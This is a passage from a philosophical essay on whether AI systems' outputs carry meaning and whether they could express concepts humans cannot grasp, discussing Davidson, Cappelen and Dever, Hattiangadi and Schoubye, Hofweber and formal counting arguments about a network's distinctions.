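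Nagel's example also involves only a partial failure of translation. People with a mental age of nine easily recognise that other adults are speaking, because they understand much of what they hear. A more direct objection to premise 5 is that Tarski's requirement concerns what a theory of truth must contain. An interpreter who cannot finish the line "'αβγ' is true if and only if" lacks a theory of truth for that language, but it does not follow that she cannot understand someone who suggests that "αβγ" is true.

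Cappelen and Dever give two reasons for expecting Davidson's method to fail, and both challenge what he says about belief. If an interpreter can see that a creature is sorting things intelligently, though not by any of her own categories, she can tell that it has beliefs without translating its words. This reply succeeds if she understands enough of the creature's other behaviour, which Davidson would allow. It is less convincing if she understands nothing else, because nobody thinks a machine that sorts coins by size is saying anything about them.

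Cappelen and Dever's other reason for thinking that an AI could express content humans cannot interpret is that AI systems may have no beliefs or desires. If the systems have none, Davidson would conclude that their outputs are not speech. To resist this conclusion, Cappelen and Dever have to deny that meaning requires beliefs and desires, and then explain what else could give an output its meaning.

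Eklund does not think Davidson's essay rules out alien languages, and answers doubts about them by asking "why not?" The coordinate language, for example, may be structurally alien even though it meets Davidson's requirement, because every sentence in it has an English translation with the same truth conditions. To allow for a language whose sentences are meant to be something other than true, such as provable, Eklund would have to reject premise 4, which equates fitting the evidence with being true.

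"Why not?" has more force against the last step of the argument than against premise 5, because it does not address the reason Davidson gives for that premise. Untranslatable languages might exist even if people could not tell them from noise. Davidson cautiously concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts, and he adds that it would be equally wrong to announce that all speakers share the same ones. The engineer still has a problem, because she needs evidence that the strings mean something.

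### Logically alien thought

An older dispute is about whether thought could follow different laws of logic from ours. Frege raised the question, and Spinelli's *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien* reviews a 2020 collection of essays about it. In one sense thought clearly could, because classical logicians accept "p or not p" as a law and intuitionist logicians do not, yet neither side believes that the other has stopped thinking logically. But both sides reject contradictions, and thought that follows none of our logical laws is much harder to imagine.

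The essays respond to a 1991 paper by the philosopher James Conant, who favours the view that logically alien thought would not be thought at all. On this view, some logical laws are part of what makes anything a thought, just as some rules are part of what makes a game chess. Quine similarly held that anyone who translates a speaker as accepting "p and not p" has mistranslated the speaker. Conant's view, which he traces to Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein, adds that if nobody can grasp what logically alien thought would be, nobody can meaningfully say that it is impossible either, so we only seemed to be asking a question when we asked whether it could exist.

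Spinelli objects that this step depends on the view that to grasp a thought, one must know how the world would have to be for it to be true and for it to be false. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl disagreed. He held that "but or home" expresses no thought, whereas "round square" has a meaning even though nobody could see or imagine a round square. People can wonder whether round squares exist and explain why they don't. If Husserl was right, people can also think about logically alien thought and conclude that it is impossible.

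In one of the essays, Peter Sullivan disputes Conant's reading of Frege and describes flat languages, in which every expression belongs to the same category. These languages have an unusual sentence structure but need not break any law of logic. In the coordinate language, for example, "mu ba" (the goat is asleep) and "ba mu" (the goat is awake) are never both true and never both false. Conant's argument therefore gives no reason to think structurally alien languages are impossible.

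Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Davidson would ask what reason we had to call the lion's noises talk. Cappelen and Dever take Wittgenstein to mean that a lion's way of life is too different from ours, but they are fairly optimistic about understanding lions, which resemble people in many of the ways that matter. They are less hopeful about the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, a single living thing with no recognisable goals. They think AI systems are an unusual mixture, because a program may have no appetites, fears or body, but people built it to do familiar jobs, such as telling ducks from geese or judging who will repay a loan.

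### What gives words their meaning

One worry about allowing that a system without beliefs could mean something is that anything then could. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a recognisable shape. If the trail spelled out "Lucie is high risk", nobody would think the ant had assessed Lucie's credit. A metasemantics should explain why a bank clerk's sentence has meaning when the ant's trail does not.

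Philosophers have proposed several explanations of how words get their meaning. Paul Grice thought that the meaning of a speaker's words depends on what she intends to communicate. David Lewis emphasised the conventions of her community. Saul Kripke thought that a name refers to whatever lies at the start of a chain of uses. People today can refer to Aristotle because they learned his name from others, who had learned it from others. For Davidson, words mean whatever a good interpreter would take them to mean. The table applies each explanation to a bank clerk who says "Lucie is high risk", and then to an AI system.

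| Source of meaning | The clerk | Problem for an AI system | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | She intends to tell a colleague that Lucie may not repay | It may have no intentions | Its programmers' intentions |
| Conventions | She and her colleagues use these words in a regular way and trust each other to be truthful | It may be unable to join in a practice of trust | The conventions that English already has |
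| Causal chains | Her use of "Lucie" goes back through other people's uses to the naming of Lucie | It may never have encountered Lucie herself | Records that Lucie caused people to write |
| Interpretability | This reading makes the best sense of what she perceives and does | It may not perceive or act | The data it receives and produces |

Cappelen and Dever think some AI systems might need an account of meaning unlike any of these. GPT-3 learned from text in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Perhaps the meaning of its output "snow is white" depends partly on how the archive's software extracts and stores text, in a way people could not fully understand. Such a proposal is hard to assess because one could substitute almost any other fact about a system for the archiving software.

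### The pet rock

Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with a conversation between Alex and Beth. Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions, and belongs to no chain of uses, and that nobody could sensibly interpret it as talking about snow. Alex agrees, but says that these are human standards. According to Alex, rocks get their meaning from their quartz crystals, and the cluster on the upper left of this one makes it say that it is snowing.

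Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with Alex's answer by comparing meaning to a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, and this definition limits what can count as one among unfamiliar creatures. If creatures had no banks, jobs or money and their economy worked by barter, their recessions could not consist of high unemployment, but they could consist of a slump in barter. They could not consist of everybody needing a haircut, because that is not an economic slowdown.

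If content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives an output its content must be able to explain why the output is true in some circumstances and false in others. A creature that reacts differently to snow and sunshine has something that could explain this. The crystals cannot explain it, because they stay where they are whatever the weather.

This answer works for a system with odd predicates, because its sentences are still true or false. It does not help with a system whose content has no truth conditions, since Alex could say that the rock's content is of some other kind. Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what content does for those who have it. The name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because of a chain of uses, and they consider why that chain should matter more than the descriptions people associate with the name. One answer is that people use names to collect and pass on information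 about distant things they know imperfectly. A name can do this better if its reference does not depend on their descriptions being right. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of explanation meta-metasemantics, because it explains why a particular metasemantics is correct.

### An AI that guides the economy

Their example is an obscure AI system that helps to guide the global economy. Somebody proposes that its outputs express probability distributions over sets of strategies for playing certain games, such as 30 per cent for one set and 70 per cent for another. The evidence is the games that the system simulates internally and plays against other AI systems, and how major stock market indices usually react to its outputs.

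These facts might connect the system with the probability distributions, but a connection alone does not make the distributions its content. Cappelen and Dever therefore ask what content is for. They suggest that attributing content to people lets us judge whether their actions are rational and whether they are right to move from one thought to another. The economic AI does not act or change its beliefs as a person does, but its designers intended it to guide the economy well and to reorganise itself to spot opportunities to do so. If attributing the distributions to it makes the best sense of its successes and failures at these tasks, then the distributions serve the purpose of content.

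The rock fails this test because there is nothing it is supposed to do. But many machines can do their jobs well or badly without representing anything. We can explain why a dishwasher left the plates dirty without saying that it misjudged them. The argument therefore depends on the distributions explaining something about the AI that an ordinary engineering description would leave out. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that the distributions make the best sense of the system in their example, but someone studying a real system would have to show this.

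A system might also have nothing that resembles action or the weighing of evidence. Cappelen and Dever would then ask why these matter to us and look for something in the system that matters for the same reasons. If that failed, they would move up another level, and they see no limit in principle to the number of levels.

Eklund doubts that facts at each level determine which facts matter at the level below, because this would create an endless chain in which everything depends on something further. Many philosophers think such chains are impossible. He proposes a single general theory of what gives any expression in any language its meaning, with more specific theories for particular languages. The general theory covers more cases than the specific ones, but it does not make them true.

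This would change how to argue with Alex but not who is right. Alex would have to show that the story about quartz follows from a theory that also gives the right results for people. The role of content could still be part of that theory, so the economic AI example does not depend on the endless hierarchy. The drawback is that philosophers do not agree on a general theory.

Eklund doubts that AI is the best evidence that we need a broader theory of content. Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that comes into existence by accident and matches a human molecule for molecule. Swampman seems to have thoughts, so any theory on which content requires an evolutionary history must be too narrow. The case for AI systems having content is weaker, because it may just be convenient to speak as if they did.

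### The argument that chatbots' outputs are meaningless

Even a chatbot's fluent English might have no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

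Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could mean something different in another language, so something has to connect a speaker with the conventions of one language. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. They think the speaker's beliefs and intentions make this connection. These can be implicit, so she need not think about conventions or be able to describe them. It is enough that she has a concept of the mammal, that the concept corresponds to one of her words, and that thoughts containing the concept lead her to use the word.

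They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit attitudes of this kind. The tokens a model processes are often word fragments that mean nothing by themselves. "Bat" receives the same numerical code whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. Networks of the same design can process protein data or brain scans, so a model has no way of telling that its numbers stand for words. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to occur together.

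Hattiangadi and Schoubye say chatbots are useful because readers supply the meaning. If a reader asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot produces a sentence about bats, she takes "bat" to refer to the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. She is in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

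The argument about "bat" leaves out much of what happens inside a language model. The model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but its layers then change the list to reflect the surrounding words. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that engineers adopted this kind of network partly because earlier systems could not separate the two meanings of a word like "bank". Researchers have also found that networks encode grammatical categories and which expressions refer to the same thing, although nobody labelled these in the training text. This shows that distinctions missing from the tokens can reappear later in the calculation, though it does not show that a model intends anything.

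### Meaning from an existing language

Grindrod mainly disputes the assumption that every meaningful use of a word requires an intention. Intentions may explain how a convention began without being necessary each time somebody follows it. He accepts that a network trained only to predict text probably has no meaningful mental states, but argues that its words can still have meaning because they belong to a language that people already use.

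Grindrod draws on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers deal directly with the person or thing named and can add new information about it, while consumers rely on information that others have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". In Grindrod's view, language models are consumers of every name they use. Unlike Evans, he does not think that a speaker must also intend to take part in the naming practice.

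Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to such replies, arguing that borrowing a name requires an intention. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is no longer referring to the emperor, because they intend to use the name differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also criticise the proposal in *Making AI Intelligible* that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the relevant information in its training data. If a famous boxer was the main source of its information about the name "Muhammad", the system would be referring to the boxer even when it gave a credit score to a customer who was also called Muhammad. One could avoid that result by also counting the customer's own file as a source, since the system uses it to calculate the score.

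Grindrod's other example comes from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who compared words to living things with a line of descent. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. A later use of the word has the same function if that history helps explain why it occurred. The ant's trail fails this condition because its resemblance to English is a coincidence. According to Grindrod, a language model meets it because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people have used each word where they did. He acknowledges that the history explains a model's use of a word in a different way than it explains a person's.

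Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English speakers' texts, so they conclude that the model cannot be responding to what the words mean. On Millikan's account, the two models' identical outputs could still have different meanings, because the words would have different histories. The example is therefore a problem only for someone who thinks that meaning must be inside the model.

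Ambiguity is more difficult for Grindrod. If nothing in a chatbot's training or in the conversation favours one kind of bat, the history of the word does not determine which is meant, because both meanings have a history. He mentions a proposal that later sentences can settle what an earlier word referred to. "Its wing is caught" would then make the previous sentence about a mammal. He admits that his account of words like "that" needs much more work, because other explanations of what they refer to often appeal to pointing or to what the speaker can see. Some outputs may therefore have no definite meaning, but "Bats are mammals" could still have one when a chatbot produces it in answer to a question about animals.

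The history of English cannot give meaning to the engineer's strings, because people have never used them. Millikan's account might still apply if the two AI systems had developed a practice of their own. One of her examples is the honeybee dance. It has a meaning because its features correspond to the location of nectar, and the dance persists because it helps the bees that watch it find the nectar. The engineer could test for a similar function by altering the strings and checking whether the system that received them did worse at its task. If it did, she would have evidence that the strings had a function before she could translate any of them. She would not yet know that they represented anything, since a password also stops working if someone alters it. To show that they represented something, she would have to find what the differences between the strings corresponded to, and by then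 she would have begun to translate them.

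## Which contents humans could learn and which they could not

The engineer could finish translating the strings only if she had the concepts they express. She might not have them yet, but people acquire new concepts throughout their lives, and some are much easier to acquire than others.

Suppose the data-mining program used to investigate the early deaths has a red light, which has flashed for some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. Cappelen and Dever use the invented word "gloobish" for things with the feature that an AI system picks out when its light flashes. The table lists five features that gloobish things might share, from the easiest for humans to learn to the hardest.

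| What people lack | What gloobish things have in common | What people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Only a word | They help to spread an unknown lung infection | A name and a short description |
| A category | They share a mixture of familiar features that nobody has thought of grouping together | Enough examples |
| A theory | They have a high value of some quantity in a science that does not exist yet | New symbols and years of training |
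| Memory and time | They meet one of several billion separate conditions | The program itself, as an instrument |
| A way of thinking | Something that no human mind can represent | Nothing would be enough |

If gloobish things help spread an infection, a few sentences would explain the flashes. The patients have the infection, the birds carry it, and the still air that comes with high pressure keeps it near the ground. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, show how quickly people can learn such a concept by describing fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which competitors jump onto a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips over, and try to land as far away as they can on the other side. Readers who had never heard of fierljeppen now have at least a rough concept of it.

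### Learning from examples

People can also learn a category that nobody can explain to them. In a typical experiment, the experimenter shows them objects of various sizes and colours and calls some of them "daxes", and they work out that a dax is anything small or red. According to one common model, learners divide their confidence among several hypotheses, favouring simple ones, and adjust it as they see more examples.

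Suppose the red light flashes for certain houses, and a researcher suspects that this depends on damp or crowding. The next table shows her confidence in each of four hypotheses, in per cent, as she watches the light respond to three houses. She assumes that the light is always accurate.

| A house is gloobish if it is | At the start | Damp, uncrowded house: flash | Dry, crowded house: flash | Damp, crowded house: flash |
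|---|---|---|---|---|
| damp | 40 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| crowded | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| damp or crowded, or both | 15 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| damp or crowded, but not both | 5 | 8 | 25 | 0 |

The light comes on at the first house. "Crowded" predicted that it would stay off, so she rules that hypothesis out. The other three hypotheses had 60 per cent of her confidence in total, so she scales them up proportionally to 100 per cent, and "damp" rises from 40 to 67 per cent. The results at the other houses rule out two more hypotheses in the same way.

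Cappelen and Dever think people might learn an AI's category from examples like these, but warn that this might not work. Examples show which things a category applies to, and people could know all of that without knowing what those things have in common. They might memorise how the light responds to every house in town and still be unable to predict how it would respond in the next town. Similarly, nobody could tell "grue" from "green" after seeing only emeralds examined before 2030.

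### Concepts that need training

Some concepts make sense only as part of a theory. Cappelen and Dever suggest that physicists before Einstein may not have been able to express everything that later physicists meant by "mass". To understand the later meaning, a physicist in 1850 would have had to learn the theory of relativity, including its equations, because no one could have taught it to her by pointing at heavy objects.

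The psychologist Susan Carey has proposed that children make a similar leap when they learn to count, through a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping. They first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. Over many months they learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean. They then notice that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one more object, which gives them a meaning for every later word at once. Scientists might acquire "gloobish" in a similar way if they learned to manipulate the symbols of a new theory before they knew what the symbols stood for.

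It is unclear whether the explanation works. *Refining the role of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026) describes the objection that an analogy cannot teach someone a concept unless they already understand how the analogy's two sides correspond. To see that "next word" corresponds to "one more", a child may already need the idea that every number has a successor, which is what she was supposed to be learning. Children do learn the concept, so the objection is about how they learn it.

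Training would not be enough if a thing counted as gloobish by meeting any one of several billion conditions, because nobody could remember them all. Doctors could still use the category, but only while the program was running. They could carry its sensor around the wards and treat the patients who made it flash, much as a colour-blind decorator can sort paint with a colour meter.

### Bridging

People who cannot translate the program's output may still have something close to it in their own language. Cappelen and Dever call finding such a match "bridging", and similarity is often enough. Frege thought that two people rarely attach exactly the same sense to a name but can understand each other if the senses are similar. If the light flashes for nearly all damp houses and few others, "damp" might be close enough in meaning for a landlord.

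Two contents can also overlap. People might grasp only part of what a flash means, just as a description of a painting captures only part of what the painting shows. Or the program's content might be cruder than ours, so that one flash corresponds to a whole group of English sentences.

If AI content and human content neither resemble each other nor overlap, people would need a rule for converting one into the other. Cappelen and Dever take their examples from philosophers, who disagree so much about content that each side can regard the other as alien. Suppose one community consists of expressivists, whose sentence "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval without describing anything. Their neighbours use sentences only to describe. The neighbours cannot translate the sentence, but they can treat it as the report "I disapprove of murder", just as they can treat "Ouch" as "I am in pain". This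 would help them predict what an expressivist will do, but it would lose the conflict between "Murder is wrong" and "Murder is not wrong", because "I disapprove of murder" and "I don't" can both be true when different people say them.

The other example is David Lewis's theory of thoughts about oneself, which uses what philosophers call centred worlds. According to Lewis, a person who thinks "I am hungry" ascribes the property of being hungry to herself. The content of her thought is that property, and a property by itself is neither true nor false. Someone who believes that all contents are true or false can convert Lucie's "I am hungry" into the claim that Lucie is hungry, which is true exactly when she is right to ascribe hunger to herself. Lewis can convert in the other direction, turning the claim that Rome is in Italy into the property of living in a world where Rome is in Italy. The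 match is again imperfect, because if Lucie lost her memory, she could read in the bank's files that Lucie was high risk without thinking "I am high risk".

These conversions are useful because the contents on both sides do similar jobs, such as explaining what people do and showing whether it is rational. To match an AI's content, one would have to describe those jobs without assuming that the content belongs to a human. The data-mining program's job was to find out what was killing people. "May be shortening people's lives" would do the same job for the town's doctors, since it would direct them to the birds and the weather. But they would not learn from it what the birds and the weather had in common, and they could not recognise the next gloobish thing without the light. Cappelen and Dever accept that bridging may produce only something similar to communication.

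### Integration and two kinds of deference

People could try to acquire the AI's content by adding a word for it to their language, instead of looking for a match. Cappelen and Dever call this integration. The obvious method is deference, letting someone else's use of a word determine what one means by it. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could.

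There are two ways to defer to the program. In semantic deference, the new word's meaning refers to the program, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the program picks out when its light flashes". In metasemantic deference, the program determines which feature the word stands for but is not part of the word's meaning. If the light in fact detects a certain infection, "gloobish" means having that infection.

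Suppose the engineers had wired the light to detect rust. If "gloobish" describes whatever the light detects, rusty nails would have been gloobish and the patients might not have been. If it stands for the infection, the patients would still have been gloobish, and the light would have been detecting something else.

Anyone can establish semantic deference by announcing a definition, but this achieves very little. Cappelen and Dever define "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knows no Greek can use "iliadic", but she has learned nothing about the poem that she could not have conveyed by quoting it. Similarly, a doctor who calls a river gloobish says only that it has the feature that makes the light flash.

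Metasemantic deference would give people the content itself, but Cappelen and Dever see two obstacles. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more about the subject, and an AI system may be neither worthy of respect nor capable of knowledge. Even if deference passes on meanings between people, it may not do so between people and machines. If the content of the machine's outputs comes from causal connections with other users, working with the system for a while might be enough to share it. If it comes from conventions that depend on trust, people may be unable to join in, because the machine cannot trust anyone.

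A precedent from physics suggests that respect matters less than it seems to. When Wilhelm Röntgen saw a screen glow near a covered tube in 1895, he called the cause "X-rays" because he did not know what it was. His word referred to a form of radiation even though he did not respect the screen or think it knew anything. Researchers could treat the red light in the same way and let "gloobish" stand for whatever property reliably triggers it. They would first need a reason to think there was a single such property. They would also be naming something the program detects, which, as with SmartCredit's scores, may not be what its output means.

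### Borrowing an alien word

Some philosophers think that borrowing words could give people access to almost anything. Hofweber (2017), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, imagines aliens who have mastered our language and can represent everything there is. They could tell us their name for an object we had never encountered, and we could then refer to it, just as we refer to Socrates by relying on earlier speakers who used his name. They might also give us a predicate, though Hofweber allows that we could then represent something without understanding it.

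Hofweber lets people borrow aliens' names for objects but not for facts, because otherwise alien facts would be too easy to express. The aliens could name one of their truths "Bertha", and we could say "Bertha is true". Our sentence would be true if and only if theirs was, but nobody would think we had learned what they knew.

Richardson discusses a different objection, from Eklund. Suppose angels have an expression that works like neither a name nor a predicate, and we announce that "F" refers to whatever it represents. Eklund replies that even if this succeeds, we would have described what the expression represents without presenting it as the angels do. To present something, in his sense, a representation must at least be true, and on a stricter version its form must also correspond to what it represents. "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" are true in the same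 circumstances, but the second seems to mention a number as well as dinosaurs. If the fact does not involve a number, the first sentence presents it better.

Richardson argues that borrowed words could present things just as well as the originals. When he lets the parts of the letter "A" stand for Socrates and for being wise, he relies on a homomorphism, which is a rule that preserves structure. If *h* converts the parts of one system into parts of another, and ∗ and ∘ are the ways of combining parts in each, then *h* is a homomorphism when

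*h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*).

Converting the parts and then combining them gives the same result as combining the parts and then converting the whole. The crossbar converts to "Socrates", the upside-down "V" to "is wise", and the whole letter to "Socrates is wise".

Nobody could write out such a rule for a truly alien expression, because that would require describing its structure in our terms. Richardson suggests instead stipulating that "F" has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the alien form correspond to reality. He concedes that this may be impossible in practice but sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

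An English speaker could stipulate that "F" does the same job as "mu" does at the start of a sentence in the coordinate language. But "F" would not make a sentence with "the goat" or "is asleep". It would need a partner that determines which of the worlds where the goat is awake belong to the set. The speaker would have to import both the partner and the rule for combining the two, and part of his language would then be structurally alien. Eklund accepts that people might learn an alien language and denies only that a familiar language could present the same things. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether English with this addition would still count as a familiar language.

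### Direct and indirect understanding

Someone might learn to produce the right sentences without understanding them. In Eklund's example, people whose language has no questions could parrot our questions without any idea of what a question is. Richardson thinks this gap in understanding is what separates alien languages from human ones.

He draws on two theories of what it takes to understand a sentence. According to the indirect theory, a listener understands a sentence if she knows, believes or perceives that it means such and such. According to the direct theory, she has to believe or entertain the content itself when she hears the sentence. A person who hears "The river is frozen" usually thinks of the river as frozen, without first thinking about what the words mean.

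Richardson concludes that people could understand an alien language indirectly but probably not directly. A doctor who hears "The river is gloobish" could know that it ascribes to the river the property that makes the light flash, but she could not think of the river as gloobish in the way she thinks of it as frozen. He compares her to someone who knows what "water" means but knows nothing about hydrogen and oxygen. The comparison overstates her understanding, because people who know no chemistry can still recognise water, drink it and predict that it will put out a fire. Indirect understanding may amount to no more than it did with "iliadic", or it may include a good deal of knowledge about when the light flashes and what happens next.

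On Richardson's account, people could directly understand some alien languages. He imagines a language that can be understood directly only by forming mental images. If people do not need mental images to understand English or any other human language, this language counts as alien. Most people can form mental images, so only those who cannot would be unable to understand it directly.

### Limits of time and limits of kind

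Whether any content is beyond every human mind depends on what "beyond" means. Hofweber gives the example of a complete list of the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth, which no one could recite. There are roughly 10²⁴ grains, so there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, and reading out one distance per second would take about 10³⁰ times the present age of the universe. But each distance can be stated in an ordinary sentence, so people lack only the time and memory to express the whole fact. Hofweber asks whether there are facts that people could not express or think even with unlimited amounts of both.

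He distinguishes such facts from those that nobody can know. Nobody will ever know, for example, whether the number of grains on 18 February 1923 was odd or even, yet anyone can think it was odd. People may also be able to state something without understanding it, like the child who knew all the words in the explanation of the checkmate but could not follow it.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the human mind has built-in limits on which problems it can solve, and so on what it can know. A lack of concepts could be one cause. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits involving syntax, abduction (coming up with hypotheses) and how the mind is implemented, and compares the limits of individuals with those of societies. The doctors might have every concept they needed to explain gloobishness and still never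 think of the right explanation. That would be a weaker kind of limit, because another group of doctors might think of it.

Fodor argued in 1975 that learning can never increase what a mind can express. His argument, as Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct it, applies to the researcher and her houses. Observations shifted her confidence among four hypotheses but could not have added a fifth. She could have added one herself by combining "damp", "crowded" and "old", but she could already express that combination. A concept that was not a combination of ones she had could never appear in her table, because she would need the concept to write it there. Similarly, no program written in Python can enable Python to express something it could not express before. Fodor concluded that people must be born with all the expressive power they will ever have.

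He allowed that people might acquire concepts in other ways, such as through brain surgery or a bump on the head, but he did not count these as learning, because they don't involve evidence. Metasemantic deference might be another way to acquire a concept. If "gloobish" can stand for whatever sets off the light, the researcher could have a word for a property that no combination of her old concepts expresses. Someone could object that she would have the word without the concept. Rule and Piantadosi reject the assumption that people either have a concept or lack it, and propose to measure how much information about it they have.

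The philosopher Colin McGinn precisely defined the idea of a built-in limit in 1989. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. He argues that human minds are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness, although it is a natural property like any other, and he thinks this is why consciousness is so difficult to explain. However, people have solved other problems after struggling with them for centuries, so difficulty alone is weak evidence of closure.

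Hofweber offers more general reasons to expect limits. A honeybee can represent where nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis, and there could be beings whose minds surpass ours as ours surpass a bee's, like the superior minds in Nagel's example. Human minds also evolved to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some of which people needed to eat or avoid. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such minds could represent every fact.

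### The universality reply

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such limit exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to a universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in a similar way, a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with machines. The comparison with bees would then be misleading, because people could in principle understand anything a superior mind could.

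Rule and Piantadosi defend a more modest claim, that people probably have no expressive power left to gain. If so, Fodor could be right that learning never raises the limit on what people can express, but it would not matter, because there would be nothing above that limit. They also emphasise that learning makes a great difference in practice, because people have very little memory and time. For example, "lift" may be a combination of simpler concepts, meaning roughly "cause to go up". A child who has learned to treat it as a single unit can then think about things that would otherwise be too complicated to keep in mind.

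Universality would let people carry out a computation but would not ensure that they grasped its content, as Lucie's credit score shows. She could work through SmartCredit's calculation with a pencil. At ten seconds for each of the 150,000 weighted connections, it would take her about 17 days without a break. She would get 13,483 along the way and 550 at the end, but she still would not know what either number meant.

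Deutsch could reply that his claim is about explanations, and that Lucie has only followed instructions. She would understand the network if she could explain why it produced her score. But the universality of computers does not guarantee that there is an explanation short enough for her to grasp. If the shortest one ran to a billion pages, she could check any page but never keep the whole explanation in mind. Deutsch would correctly call this a shortage of memory, but that would not make it easier for Lucie to learn what her score meant.

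### Facts with the wrong structure

If the human mind lacked a way of putting thoughts together, neither borrowed names nor extra memory would help. Hofweber considers this the most serious kind of limit. In his example, "The goat is awake because it is raining" connects two sentences with "because", which a language with only subjects and predicates could not express. He sees no reason to assume that human languages have every resource of this sort. He proposes an incommunicability test for facts that are beyond us in this way. A creature who could represent such a fact and spoke our language perfectly would still be unable to communicate it to us.

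If such facts exist, it is puzzling that nobody ever runs into one. Hofweber explains this with an analogy from arithmetic. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so a creature that could think only of whole numbers and these three operations would never come across ½, although infinitely many fractions lie between any two of its numbers. It would naturally conclude that there were no other numbers. If it learned to divide, or if somebody gave it ½, it could reach numbers it had never thought of. Human thought may be closed in the same way, if the causes and explanations of whatever we can represent are always things we can represent too.

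The analogy works only because Hofweber does not let the creature use variables or words like "something". With those, it could ask whether something gives 1 when added to itself, and so describe ½ before anyone showed it a fraction. People have such words, so they may be able to describe what they cannot otherwise represent. Eklund thinks they can do this with alien languages.

Hofweber also gives an argument that people can express every fact. His case for hidden facts assumes that facts form a collection, some of which people can express. But a girl who wants a unicorn wants something, even though there are no unicorns, so the word "something" does not always pick out a member of a collection. Sometimes it only generalises over ways of completing a sentence. If "every fact" works like this, then "People can express every fact" sums up an endless list of true claims: people can express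 that snow is white, people can express that goats sleep, and so on for every sentence of the speaker's own language, with borrowed names for objects allowed.

Hofweber's argument looks like a trick, and he compares it to a person claiming to own everything when by "everything" they mean their own belongings. He replies that this person is ignoring things that exist, whereas on his view there is no larger collection of facts to ignore. He holds that aliens might have better spaceships than ours but could not represent more facts, and that if people could not express what an output means even in principle, it would have no content. Davidson reached a similar conclusion by arguing from translation. Hofweber's version depends on whether phrases like "that snow is white" refer to things, which philosophers of language still dispute. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*,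 also argues against describing the limits of human thought in terms of facts or truths that people cannot express.

If a machine spoke fluent English, people could try Hofweber's incommunicability test on "gloobish". If the machine taught even one person what the word meant, that would prove that a human mind could hold the content. If it failed, the lessons might have been too short or badly designed, the content might have been too complicated to remember, or the light might have meant nothing. More failures would make it reasonable to stop trying, but they could not show that the content was beyond human minds in principle.

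## Formal arguments about whether a machine's concepts must match human ones

Lessons in "gloobish" could test only one concept at a time, so some researchers have looked to mathematics for a more general answer. One argument, based on counting, is that a network could make far more distinctions than people could describe. Another gives conditions under which two reasoners who make the same predictions must have corresponding concepts.

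### Counting possible distinctions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines M as the set of all distinctions that a particular language model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as whether a passage is about Paris. X is the rest of M (X = M \ H), and the paper calls its members xeno-representations.

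X contains whatever people have no adequate concept for, though Pierucci and colleagues allow that people may eventually understand some of its members. If a machine in 1850 had used the relativistic notion of mass, that notion would have belonged to X until physicists learned relativity, and to H afterwards. Finding a member of X would therefore not establish cognitive closure in McGinn's sense.

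One formal argument relies on counting the properties of a network's internal states. Suppose part of a network has two units, each of which is either on or off, so it has four possible states. A property is any set of these states. "Both units are on" picks out one state, and "exactly one unit is on" picks out two. Each of the four states is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. In general, N states have 2ᴺ properties, so each additional state doubles the number of properties.

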